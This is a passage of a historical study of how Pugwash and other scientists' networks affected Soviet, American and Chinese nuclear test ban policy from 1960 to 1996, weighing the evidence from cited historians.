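Scientists had already tried to help. In a letter of January 1960, Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting in Geneva to resolve technical disagreements in the official talks (Evangelista, 1995, *The Paradox of State Strength*, citing the party archive in Moscow). The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then had to ask the party's Central Committee to let a delegation go. In December 1961 the American chemist Linus Pauling wrote to Khrushchev, suggesting that he invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet colleagues in the Soviet Union (Oregon State University, 1961).

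### The sealed stations of 1962

Pugwash held its tenth conference in London from 3 to 7 September 1962. Three American and three Soviet participants proposed a way to check for underground tests with far fewer inspectors, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *A-Test Ban* (1962). Their "black boxes" were unmanned seismic stations with recording equipment sealed to stop the host country from altering the records. The Federation of American Scientists explained that the stations would be placed in areas with many earthquakes, under some form of outside supervision. Instruments close to a tremor pick up details that fade with distance, so their records could show that some suspicious tremors were ordinary earthquakes.

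Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev (1962) accepted the idea in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. He offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, and more near the borders. He wrote that he had no doubts about the existing means of detection and was agreeing only to remove American doubts. He had heard that very prominent Americans had approved the plan along with the Soviet participants, and he concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement" and that governments could move quickly.

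President Kennedy first replied, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the Pugwash suggestions were interesting and worth developing. But his own scientists wanted many more than two or three stations, and they still wanted some inspections because the machines would leave the cause of some tremors in doubt.

By late December Kennedy was less receptive to the plan. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that none of the American signatories had represented the government or consulted responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. He took their signatures to mean only that the subject deserved further study. Khrushchev credited the plan to two British participants, Edward Bullard and William Penney, while Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal.

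Khrushchev seems to have read too much into the American signatures. Soviet delegates travelled with the party's permission, and he may have assumed that eminent Americans had similar backing. The Americans' independence made their agreement more credible as scientific opinion, but it also meant Kennedy could disown it.

Kennedy had technical objections too. The three sites Khrushchev had named by then lay outside the zones with the most earthquakes. Stations at those sites would help to detect tremors but do little to show which were natural. Kennedy wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that unmanned stations would make a real difference only in very large numbers, and that someone might interfere with them. In December his government still held that unmanned stations could not replace inspections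 (Hansard, 1962).

### Three inspections or seven

The argument then turned to how many inspections each country would allow in a year. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) that he had based the American figure on a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had put the number of such tremors in their country at no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the quota could rise to 20 for 100 tremors. Better instruments later allowed Dean to ask for eight to ten inspections.

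With 60 unidentified tremors, three inspections would have covered one in 20. Dean thought even this ratio overstated their value, because the United States could never risk using up its quota, so two or three inspections would in practice amount to one. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, rejected the idea that the number of inspections should depend on the number of tremors.

| Date | Soviet offer | American demand |
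|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| November 1962 | 2 or 3, by invitation | 8 to 10 |
| January 1963 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might accept between two and four. Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten, at a meeting in New York the day after the American elections of November 1962. Roland Timerbaev, who later collected the American appeals on missile defence, also attended. Dean was defending his own conduct, and by his own account he had earlier told Kuznetsov that the Americans would be reasonable about numbers once Moscow accepted inspection in principle, which a Soviet diplomat could have taken as a hint that they would accept fewer.

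American and Soviet officials met ten times between 14 and 31 January 1963. According to the *Editorial Note* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, they exchanged a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations and measurements of background noise at possible sites. The Soviet side then broke off the talks.

By February the two sides were only four or five inspections apart, but seismologists could not settle the terms, just as the experts could not in Sebenius's example of the polluted lake. The right number depended on how much cheating the Americans would risk and how many foreigners the Soviet leaders would tolerate. Kennedy also had to think of the Senate, which would vote on any treaty.

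### What Pugwash contributed to the 1963 treaty

The two leaders had other reasons to want an agreement. Another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian quotes messages they exchanged on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis ended, in which both promised to return to disarmament. Kennedy named a test ban as a priority. British, American and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a compilation of American diplomats' recollections. Time's *The Spirit of Moscow* describes Khrushchev as ready to achieve more by attempting less. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came into force on 10 October 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but underground testing continued.

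The sealed stations were a way to police underground tests, which the treaty did not cover, so Pugwash cannot take credit for the treaty's main terms. Western governments had long favoured a partial ban of this kind. The United States had proposed starting with atmospheric tests in February 1960, and in the autumn of 1962 Kennedy told Khrushchev that they were close to a partial treaty. Khrushchev's response to such proposals was that he could accept a partial ban only if underground tests also stopped while negotiations on them continued. In July 1963 he dropped that condition and agreed to a narrower ban than the Pugwash scientists were working for.

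Rotblat made a better case for the scientists in a letter that Pugwash (1963) reprinted in its newsletter. The science writer John Maddox had pointed out that the black box was not an original Pugwash idea. Rotblat conceded that someone might have proposed it earlier, but argued that it became important only when eminent American and Soviet scientists put it forward together. Khrushchev's letter supports this argument, since it was the joint approval that encouraged Khrushchev.

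Rotblat also believed that the scheme had significantly narrowed the gap between the official positions, which is less certain. Khrushchev did move from refusing all inspections to offering two or three a year, but this roughly restored the Soviet offer of August 1960, and he confirmed it only after the Cuban crisis. Pugwash helped to restart discussion of a complete ban and gave Khrushchev a respectable reason to accept some outside checks, though he might well have returned to his earlier offer without Pugwash. The National Security Archive lists world opinion, pressure from allies and fear of nuclear proliferation among the concerns behind American policy, and none of these three depended on Pugwash.

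The Pugwash scientists kept looking for a way to ban underground tests. At their conference in Dubrovnik in September 1963, they recommended a joint seismological programme with a full exchange of records. Rotblat also reported a new suggestion that a country could demand more inspections than its quota if it deposited a large sum, say 100 million dollars, which it would lose if its suspicion proved unjustified. The deposit would discourage inspections meant only for spying or harassment. No such proposal led to a complete ban under Brezhnev.

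### Gorbachev's moratorium and the American seismologists

Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. At the end of July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and went on testing in Nevada. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

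The idea of a unilateral halt reached Gorbachev through other channels as well as Pugwash. Evangelista's account of the moratorium draws on a June 1984 speech by Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who had co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Lown called for a "unique initiative". His Soviet co-founder, Yevgeny Chazov, was the physician in charge of the Soviet leaders' health and could easily get a message to them.

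Soviet leaders also had their own precedent, since Khrushchev had unilaterally stopped testing in March 1958 and called on the West to follow. A halt was good publicity whether or not the Americans joined it, so Gorbachev's moratorium is weak evidence that scientists changed a leader's mind. Herbert Abrams, who reviewed Evangelista's book, made the cautious claim that the moratorium was at least partly the work of these outside groups and that the defence and foreign ministries had not thought of it.

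The seismic monitoring that followed is better evidence. Its main Soviet sponsor was Yevgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, the post that Mikhail Millionshchikov had held during the missile defence talks. Velikhov had attended Pugwash conferences, and the committee he led, of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, worked with the Federation of American Scientists. He also advised Gorbachev, so the transnational network could reach the Soviet leader through him.

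In May 1986 the Soviet Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, that let each side's scientists place seismic stations near the other country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Semipalatinsk site. Because of the moratorium, they had no Soviet tests to record. They measured the background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which helps to determine how small an explosion such instruments could detect. In July Gorbachev also received an international group of scientists campaigning to end testing.

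Letting foreigners with scientific instruments into this region went against decades of Soviet secrecy. The plan came from identifiable people, one of whom had access to Gorbachev. Gorbachev approved it even though it exposed a military area and Washington made no matching concession. This is close to the strongest kind of evidence described earlier. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 probably also influenced Gorbachev's decisions to extend the moratorium and support the seismic project.

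Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, thought instead that the Soviet government had become more open because it had decided it could learn more from inspections than the Americans could. Evangelista answers with two later cases in which Soviet authorities let Americans see a disputed radar at Krasnoyarsk and a laser research site without asking to inspect anything in return. Nitze's explanation fits the seismic agreement, which was formally reciprocal, somewhat better. But Soviet scientists could learn little from stations in Nevada that they could not have learned more easily in other ways, because American society was already far more open.

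### Gorbachev's remark and Rubinson's review

The most quoted evidence for Pugwash's influence in these years is a private remark attributed to Gorbachev. He reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in forming his views against nuclear weapons, and singled out Velikhov and Georgy Arbatov, head of the Academy's institute for the study of the United States. The historian Rubinson (2019) reports the conversation in *Pugwash literature review*. Karnofsky (2019) quotes the passage in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose funding supported the review.

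The report is second-hand, and both men had reasons to remember the conversation warmly. Rotblat had devoted much of his life to Pugwash, and Gorbachev lost nothing by being generous to an admirer. The remark is also about Gorbachev's general outlook, so it doesn't show who persuaded him to stop testing or to admit the seismologists. Velikhov and Arbatov would have advised him even if they had never attended a conference. Still, the remark fits other evidence about Velikhov's role, and Gorbachev had no obvious need to exaggerate.

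Rubinson's overall verdict is favourable. He found that historians connect Pugwash mainly with the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences. He judged that its influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, relying partly on the historian Lawrence Wittner, who credits the antinuclear movement as a whole. Karnofsky took the review as a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics, but noted that he had not examined a detailed case for its impact. For 1963, the correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev supports a more modest claim about Pugwash's influence than the participants made.

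Rubinson also notes that the record has gaps because the conferences were private, the organisation was complicated, and it has no institutional archive. National Pugwash groups sometimes worked with their governments and sometimes against them, so a finding about one group may not hold for another. Without a central archive, historians must rely on government papers and participants' memories, so they are more likely to find episodes in which a leader mentioned Pugwash in writing, as Khrushchev did, than conversations that led nowhere.

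Historians have paid less attention to Pugwash's funding and the effect of anticommunism than to the treaties. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed 50,000 dollars a year, and in most years it managed on about half of that. Cyrus Eaton, the early patron, was on friendly terms with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave American anticommunists grounds to attack the conferences. Such attacks may have made it harder for the scientists to get a hearing in Washington.

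### Centralised and fragmented states

Risse-Kappen (1994) offered a general explanation for this uneven record. In *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, he compared how Western ideas about arms control and "common security" fared in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States. He argued that a transnational network must first get into a country's political system and then help build a coalition strong enough to win. A country's domestic structure affects both steps and can make one easy and the other hard.

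In his chapter *Transnational Relations, Domestic Structures, and Security Policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista argues that Soviet centralisation could help a network once it was inside. A centralised state has few points of entry, and the leadership guards them, but if a network persuades the leader, he can impose its idea on everyone below him. In a fragmented state, outsiders can approach legislators, agencies, journalists and many officials, but each of these has only a little power, and opponents can approach them too. Evangelista recalls that scholars in the 1970s had expected outsiders to have the most influence in open democracies and the least on Soviet security policy.

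In Moscow, Gorbachev's support was enough to open a closed region to the seismic project. In Washington, Evangelista notes, most senior officials were unenthusiastic, but this had little effect. The project needed export licences, visas and permission to set up stations, and middle- and lower-level officials decided most of these routinely. Exporting sensitive equipment went rather smoothly, but Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas. The NRDC could carry out its experiment without the US president's support, although it could not make him stop testing.

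Under Brezhnev, the Soviet state was just as centralised and Soviet scientists still attended Pugwash, but they did not obtain a complete test ban. Centralisation increases the effect of a leader's beliefs but cannot explain why he comes to hold them. That depends on his advisers, his other aims and the timing.

Risse-Kappen also hesitates to call the Soviet reformers an epistemic community. He argues that their agreement came mostly from shared values. Others recognised their expertise only once Gorbachev relied on them, and opponents in Moscow continued to dispute it. His doubt applies best to broad ideas such as common security. The scientists who worked on test detection made a narrower claim, that instruments could pick up small explosions, which they could test. But Velikhov's influence also owed a great deal to Gorbachev's decision to listen to him.

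### Russia after the Soviet system weakened

Evangelista finds that the scientists lost influence when centralisation broke down, as would be expected if centralisation had helped them. From 1989 on, Soviet and then Russian scientists could speak, travel and organise more freely, but they had less success in getting their policies carried out. He calls this the paradox of state strength. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, described the same problem from the government's side, saying that people carry out orders from above only if they share the leaders' interests or fear them.

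Opponents of a test ban also gained from the new freedom. Soviet legislators, many of them military officers, argued publicly that their country should keep testing as long as the United States did. American supporters of missile defence could now look for allies in Moscow, and in 1990 one cited an article in a Soviet military journal as a sign that opinion there was moving their way. Meanwhile, the American scientists who favoured a test ban grew more influential. Evangelista gives Frank von Hippel and two NRDC specialists, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, much of the credit for President Clinton's 1993 reversal of Reagan and Bush's testing policy.

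The evidence from Kazakhstan fits less neatly, because public protest there achieved something that decades of private conferences had not. A mass movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, and named Nevada after the American test site, demanded the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site. By the spring of 1990 the Soviet government had agreed to close it. A more open system had made the protest effective. The movement had no effect on American testing plans. Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate at the White House.

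It also matters whether one measures the scientists' influence or the outcome they wanted. The Soviet Union tested once more, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in October 1990, over the protests of regional leaders. Russia held no further tests in the period that Evangelista studied. In June 1992 Pugwash's executive committee was still appealing to Presidents Bush and Yeltsin for a permanent ban, as Spector reported in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin*. By then the scientists had less influence in Moscow than under Gorbachev, yet testing had stopped. Lack of money, the loss of the Kazakh site and the end of the Cold War can all help explain why.

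These changes coincided with the change in domestic structure, so comparing Russia before and after 1991 cannot separate their effects. Evangelista's argument is more convincing for the seismic project, where the same proposal was put to two different political systems in the same year.

### The six conditions in 1962–63 and 1985–87

| Condition | 1962–63 | 1985–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Partly. The Americans spoke for themselves, but none was a seismologist, and the Soviet party controlled who attended. | Partly. The American scientists opposed their own government's policy. Velikhov held state posts and advised Gorbachev. |
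| Leaders' uncertainty | Weak. Both leaders already had firm views on inspection. | Partly, in Moscow. Gorbachev was new and looking for alternatives. Reagan's government was not. |
| State access | Yes. The proposal reached Khrushchev within three weeks, and Kennedy through him. | Yes in Moscow, through Velikhov. Weak at the top in Washington. |
| Technical monopoly | No. Kennedy had his own scientific advisers, who wanted more stations and inspections. | No. Both governments had military and weapons experts of their own. |
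| Policy window | Yes, after the Cuban crisis. | Yes in Moscow, after a change of leader and then Chernobyl. No in Washington. |
| Authority over the builders | Yes. Both governments controlled their test sites. | Yes. Gorbachev could halt Soviet tests, but only the American government could halt those in Nevada. |

Neither episode produced a complete ban, although the scientists had good access to Moscow both times. In 1962–63 the Americans' own experts found the scientists' plan inadequate. In 1985–87 Gorbachev accepted much of what the scientists proposed, but he would not give up testing indefinitely while the United States continued. A policy that rivals must adopt together requires the conditions to hold in both capitals at about the same time.

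## Chinese nuclear scientists from Pugwash to the 1996 test ban

Chinese scientists discussed nuclear weapons with foreign colleagues in two periods. Between 1957 and 1960 they attended the Pugwash conferences, while their government was starting to build its first bomb. From 1988 Chinese weapons designers met privately with a committee of American scientists, and in 1996 China signed the complete test ban that Pugwash scientists had sought for decades. Historians know of no Chinese policy that the earlier contacts changed. The later meetings may have had some effect, but Chinese leaders also had strong diplomatic reasons to sign.

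### Zhou Peiyuan and his instructions

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957. He was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth, and he led the Chinese delegation to the sixth, in Moscow in 1960. According to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (Barrett, 2018), senior Communist Party officials directly helped choose the Chinese participants, shape their message and set their aims. The historian Gordon Barrett adds, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), that foreign affairs officials prepared Zhou for the conferences and debriefed him afterwards.

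The aims included winning over foreign scientists who might sympathise with China and showing that China and the Soviet Union stood together. Neither required Zhou to bring home new ideas. In 1960 the officials may also have wanted to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration, probably because they had few other ways to reach it while Washington did not recognise the People's Republic. The Moscow conference opened less than three weeks after Kennedy's election. The Americans there included Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's future science adviser, whom Zhou already knew from earlier conferences, as Wang (2019) notes in *Controlled Exchanges*.

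Beijing was already losing interest in Pugwash by then. In September 1960 the party group in China's scientific and technical association wrote an influential assessment of the conferences. Officials had come to think that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash, and that it was harder to use for Chinese purposes than other international bodies. Zhou endorsed this view in October, though Barrett suspects that he was going along with the prevailing politics. China sent a delegation to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of unity with the Soviet Union. After the two countries quarrelled openly, China no longer had that reason to attend and stopped answering Pugwash's invitations.

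The American members made matters worse by breaking with Cyrus Eaton, whose links with Moscow had come to embarrass them. Chinese officials liked Eaton, who had attacked American policy towards China, and in 1962 they were still citing the break as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

China also stood to lose from what Pugwash was working for. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the Chinese bomb project, to draft a response to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Zhu called the treaty a "big scam". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China still had to make its first tests in the atmosphere. He concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop China from getting the bomb. He was partly right, since Kennedy had hoped that a test ban might somehow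 do that. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

### How the Soviet delegates carried ideas home

Soviet officials controlled their delegates just as closely. The historian Fabian Lüscher writes in Kraft and Sachse's volume that the party's Central Committee approved the members of the first Soviet delegation. One delegate, officially a translator, was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives covering almost every eventuality. In their reports, they were careful to say they had followed the party line, because their permission to keep attending depended on it.

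Even so, they brought proposals back to Moscow. At the 1958 conference the physicist Leo Szilard suggested informal talks among a small group of American and Soviet scientists. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev that June with the support of the head of the Soviet atomic programme. The party leadership agreed within weeks. The first meeting took place in Moscow in 1960, right after the Pugwash conference, and it led to the study group that later argued about missile defences.

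In October 1959 Topchiev sent the Central Committee a paper by Szilard that argued for mutual deterrence, which contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. He could do this safely because he attacked the argument, telling the Committee that the paper was cynical and should not appear in the Soviet press.

American anticommunists called Pugwash a communist front, and there was some basis for the charge. In August 1957, the Soviet Central Committee followed a suggestion from the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and ordered a press campaign that used the conferences to support Soviet policy. That same month, 198 Soviet scientists followed party orders to sign a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal on nuclear tests. States can influence their scientists, as well as the other way around. When Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at the third conference, some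 Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates only repeated their government's position. Topchiev replied that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government, and the telegram is consistent with both interpretations.

But Pugwash was not a front, because it did not take orders. China left because it could not get its way there. In 1979 the chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee urged the organisation to appeal to the Chinese government over its invasion of Vietnam. Pugwash's officers were wary of being used in the quarrel and instead proposed a meeting of scientists from the countries involved.

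Delegates whose government dictates what they say can still report what they hear. Topchiev could do this because he had standing with the Soviet leadership, and because Soviet leaders could use the information while negotiating with Washington about nuclear tests. Zhou could also reach his country's leaders, since officials debriefed him and Zhou Enlai had long known him. But Chinese leaders had already decided to build a bomb and were not negotiating about nuclear arms with anyone, so what he heard about restraint did not bear on any decision they still had to make.

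### China's return in 1985

Pugwash's officers and their friends spent 25 years trying to bring the Chinese back. In 1965 the Oxford chemist Dorothy Hodgkin and the American biophysicist Alexander Rich planned an informal meeting in Ghana. The Ghanaian academy was to issue the invitations so that nobody would have to mention Pugwash. A coup in Ghana in February 1966 ended the plan, and the Cultural Revolution then cut off most contact with scientists in China.

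Zhou spoke very differently on and off the record in these years. In February 1977 he turned down an invitation in a letter that repeated the themes of his recent newspaper articles against the Gang of Four, the recently ousted radical leaders. In July 1979 he met Martin Kaplan, Pugwash's secretary general, in the canteen of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Zhou took him aside on the pretext of explaining that he had no time to talk. In less than eight minutes, he told Kaplan that a Chinese return would still cause great difficulties, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He also suggested that Kaplan try informal conversations at physics meetings, which Chinese scientists could attend without political trouble.

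China returned to Pugwash in July 1985, at a conference in Campinas, Brazil. Its relations with Moscow were improving, and it was preparing a peace campaign for the United Nations' International Year of Peace. Zhou, who was over 80, again led the delegation. It included a physicist who had helped develop the Chinese hydrogen bomb and a representative of an association linked to the party's foreign affairs department. Zhou's speech on the anniversary of the Russell-Einstein manifesto mostly set out Chinese policy. A review of Barrett's later book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, describes a similar pattern across Chinese science, in which the party's aims set the limits of foreign contacts and scientists pursued personal and professional exchanges within them.

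### Panofsky and the weapons designers

The weapons scientists, meanwhile, had acquired their own reason to study arms control. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the heads of the weapons programme and gave up atmospheric testing because of international pressure. Zhu Guangya and his colleagues realised that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. They expected the United States to push next for a complete test ban, which would stop their underground tests too.

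Their chance to learn more came through Wolfgang Panofsky, an American particle physicist who was advising the Chinese government on a collider in Beijing. Panofsky also chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up in 1980. The committee held private talks with Soviet scientists. Foundations paid for it, but it kept the US government informed. Through it, Chinese designers would be talking to people who understood weapons design, including Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Richard Garwin, who had helped make the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon.

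On 23 May 1988 Panofsky, accompanied only by a student who took notes, met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts in Beijing. Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, was among them. Zhu Guangya, by then a leading figure in COSTIND, the defence science commission in charge of the weapons programme, did not attend. Neither did Zhou Peiyuan, whom Panofsky had expected. Wang suspects a division of labour in which Zhou represented China's interest in peace to the public while Zhu's associates handled the serious discussions.

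Panofsky told the meeting that the ABM Treaty was especially useful to China, because a small arsenal deters an enemy only if the enemy has no effective defence against it. He also said that American talks with Soviet scientists had helped persuade Moscow to accept the treaty, though the surviving evidence does not prove this. The Chinese participants asked who paid for CISAC and whether governments took its advice. One said that China had no comparable private body, and that scientists who took government money for such talks would not be speaking independently. Panofsky replied that he had met the same problem with the Soviet Union and that the talks were still worth having.

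Panofsky needed Zhu's agreement and reached him through T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate in physics. Lee and Zhu had gone to the United States in 1946 in a group of students sent by the Nationalist government to learn how to make atomic bombs. Lee arranged a lunch for the next day, where Zhu said the idea was politically sensitive but promised to do his best. Lee also vouched for Panofsky in a letter to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over defence policy.

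The Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, approved the first formal meeting, which six Chinese specialists attended in October 1988. Zhu was again absent, but the six reported to him every night, and he suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. Hu Side, a weapons physicist and one of the six, described this arrangement in 2012. At the closing banquet, Panofsky tried to tell Zhu about the talks. He noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

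In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, which served as CISAC's regular partner. COSTIND sponsored the group at first, and the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament did so later. The association called itself non-governmental, and Zhou Peiyuan had been its first president. All the group's members were government employees, and Hu Side and others at its core came from the institute that designs Chinese warheads.

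### Technical arguments and national interests

Hu's argument at the October 1988 meeting shows how hard it was to separate the scientists' judgement from their country's interest. He argued that a ban on all tests above ten kilotons would achieve little. A hydrogen bomb is set off by a smaller fission bomb, the primary, which usually yields less than ten kilotons, so designers could still test the part that gave them the most trouble. Hu proposed instead that the United States and the Soviet Union cut their tests to between one and three a year.

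This was a real technical argument that weapons designers on both sides could follow, but it also suited China. China carried out 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, about 1.4 a year, so it could have accepted the same quota with almost no change to its testing. At the May meeting, a Chinese participant had said openly that his country preferred a quota because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable.

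Chinese participants showed some signs of independent thinking. Officially, China held that the two superpowers must first make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but several Chinese participants privately told the Americans that these preconditions had softened. At a meeting in Irvine, California, in October 1991, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. Wang finds this remarkable from someone who had devoted his career to building them. But Zhu also recommended that all nuclear powers renounce the first use of them, which had long been official Chinese policy, so the speech is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

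### The dispute over signing

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) reconstructs the debate inside the Chinese government, partly from interviews. The army and the weapons laboratories did not oppose a treaty in principle, but said China was not technically ready for one. The Americans had tested far more and were spending heavily on ways to keep their warheads reliable without further explosions. The Chinese scientists feared that if the United States also built missile defences, China might no longer be able to retaliate.

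The foreign ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. It said a constructive position would give its diplomats more room for manoeuvre, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further and maintain peaceful conditions for economic growth. The leadership sided with the ministry.

CISAC's Chinese partners thus came largely from the institutions that lost the argument. The ministry won by arguing about reputation and diplomacy, and it did not need American physicists for that. However, Zou Yunhua, a military officer who was Zhu's assistant and had attended both meetings in 1988, wrote in January 1994 that a complete ban was inevitable. She later served in the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The contacts with CISAC probably helped people like her to negotiate well and to prepare their colleagues for the result.

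Part of that preparation was to finish testing first. In 1986, Zhu and others had persuaded the government to speed up its underground tests, and they did so again after 1992 to perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Gill and Medeiros think some of China's early demands in Geneva, including an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions of the kind once proposed for large engineering works, also gained time for the testing programme. China announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after its last test, and signed the treaty that September.

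The scientists' knowledge of foreign arms control had therefore helped China complete its weapons before accepting the ban. The original idea cannot have come from CISAC, since the scientists foresaw the ban two years before Panofsky's first meeting. But talks meant to restrain an arms programme can also help its managers work out how much time they have left.

### Learning or adaptation

In his 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked which of the two explained Chinese policy. A government learns, in this sense, when it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure. It adapts when it keeps those beliefs but changes its behaviour because the old behaviour has become too damaging. Haas's theory requires learning, because it holds that experts have influence by changing how leaders understand their interests. The distinction also matters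 in practice, because a government that has only adapted may change back once the pressure eases.

The best evidence for learning concerns the experts. Zhu enlarged COSTIND's staff for arms control studies in 1990 and began training students in the physics of arms control. In a 1992 paper, he and a co-author wrote that a new weapon usually starts a new round of the arms race, and that scientists should show leaders what it can really do. American arms control advocates had long said much the same. According to Hsu's *Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policymaking* (1999), a small group of specialists in the nuclear establishment were by 1999 the only people in China with a firm grasp of both the strategic and the technical questions.

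It is harder to show that the leaders learned. The treaty was a real concession for China, which had never before agreed in a multilateral treaty to a verifiable limit on its own weapons capabilities. Garwin counts the Chinese signature among CISAC's important achievements. Panofsky believed that the meetings had probably helped persuade China to drop its objection to a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, which cleared the way for it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But both men were judging their own work, and Panofsky's claim is hard to reconcile with China's demand in Geneva two years later that such explosions be exempted. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had resisted the Americans on this point, eventually changed his mind, but he attributed the change to his own worries about radioactive pollution.

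The evidence for adaptation is stronger, because the pressure on China was heavy and its timing fits. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. In late 1996, after China had signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a package of loans worth about 5.3 billion dollars, and Japan restored the grants the following year. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested. From February 1996, after France had finished its last series of tests, China was the only country still testing. When China announced its moratorium, it described the decision as partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros add that officials justified the signature by citing national interest rather than shared security.

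Pressure of this kind works only on a government that minds being isolated. Chinese leaders minded isolation more than usual in the early 1990s, when they were trying to restore the country's reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. On balance, the leaders adapted to the pressure, while some of their experts learned about arms control. China would probably have signed the test ban in 1996 even if Panofsky had never gone to Beijing, but fewer people there would have understood the treaty.

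### Spy fears and the end of laboratory exchanges

The meetings between CISAC and Zhu's group also brought together experts from the two countries' nuclear laboratories, who later worked together on practical projects. Their main project of the late 1990s was a joint demonstration of how to guard and keep track of nuclear material, for which American laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software.

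The programme ended in 1999. That year a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, including that of the advanced W-88. American investigators also suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of passing on secrets. The Chinese government denied the theft and said that its own scientists had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros consider the extent of the theft unclear. They point out that China would have found it easier to stop testing if it had stolen designs or if its own work was more advanced than outsiders had assumed.

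Hsu, an analyst at the American Sandia laboratories who had worked with the exchange programme, argued for keeping the contacts because they increased the knowledge and influence of the Chinese arms control experts. Members of Congress worried that visitors would learn too much. Both views rested on the fact that the Chinese scientists worked inside the weapons programme, which made them worth talking to but also made the talks look dangerous.

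CISAC's own meetings continued, and in 2008 they produced an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. In 2017 the two countries worked together to remove enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana. Beijing wanted Washington to apologise for the Cox Report and acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been legal and useful to both countries before widening such cooperation, but Congress refused.

By 2026 neither China nor the United States had ratified the test ban, which cannot enter into force without both. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, but it has been enlarging its arsenal, which the treaty does not limit. One would expect this of a government that accepted a specific restriction without adopting the wider case for restraint.

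### How the conditions held in China

| Condition | 1957–64 | 1988–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | No. Officials set the delegates' message and aims. | Partly. Zhu directed the Chinese side from outside the room, but some participants went beyond official positions in private. |
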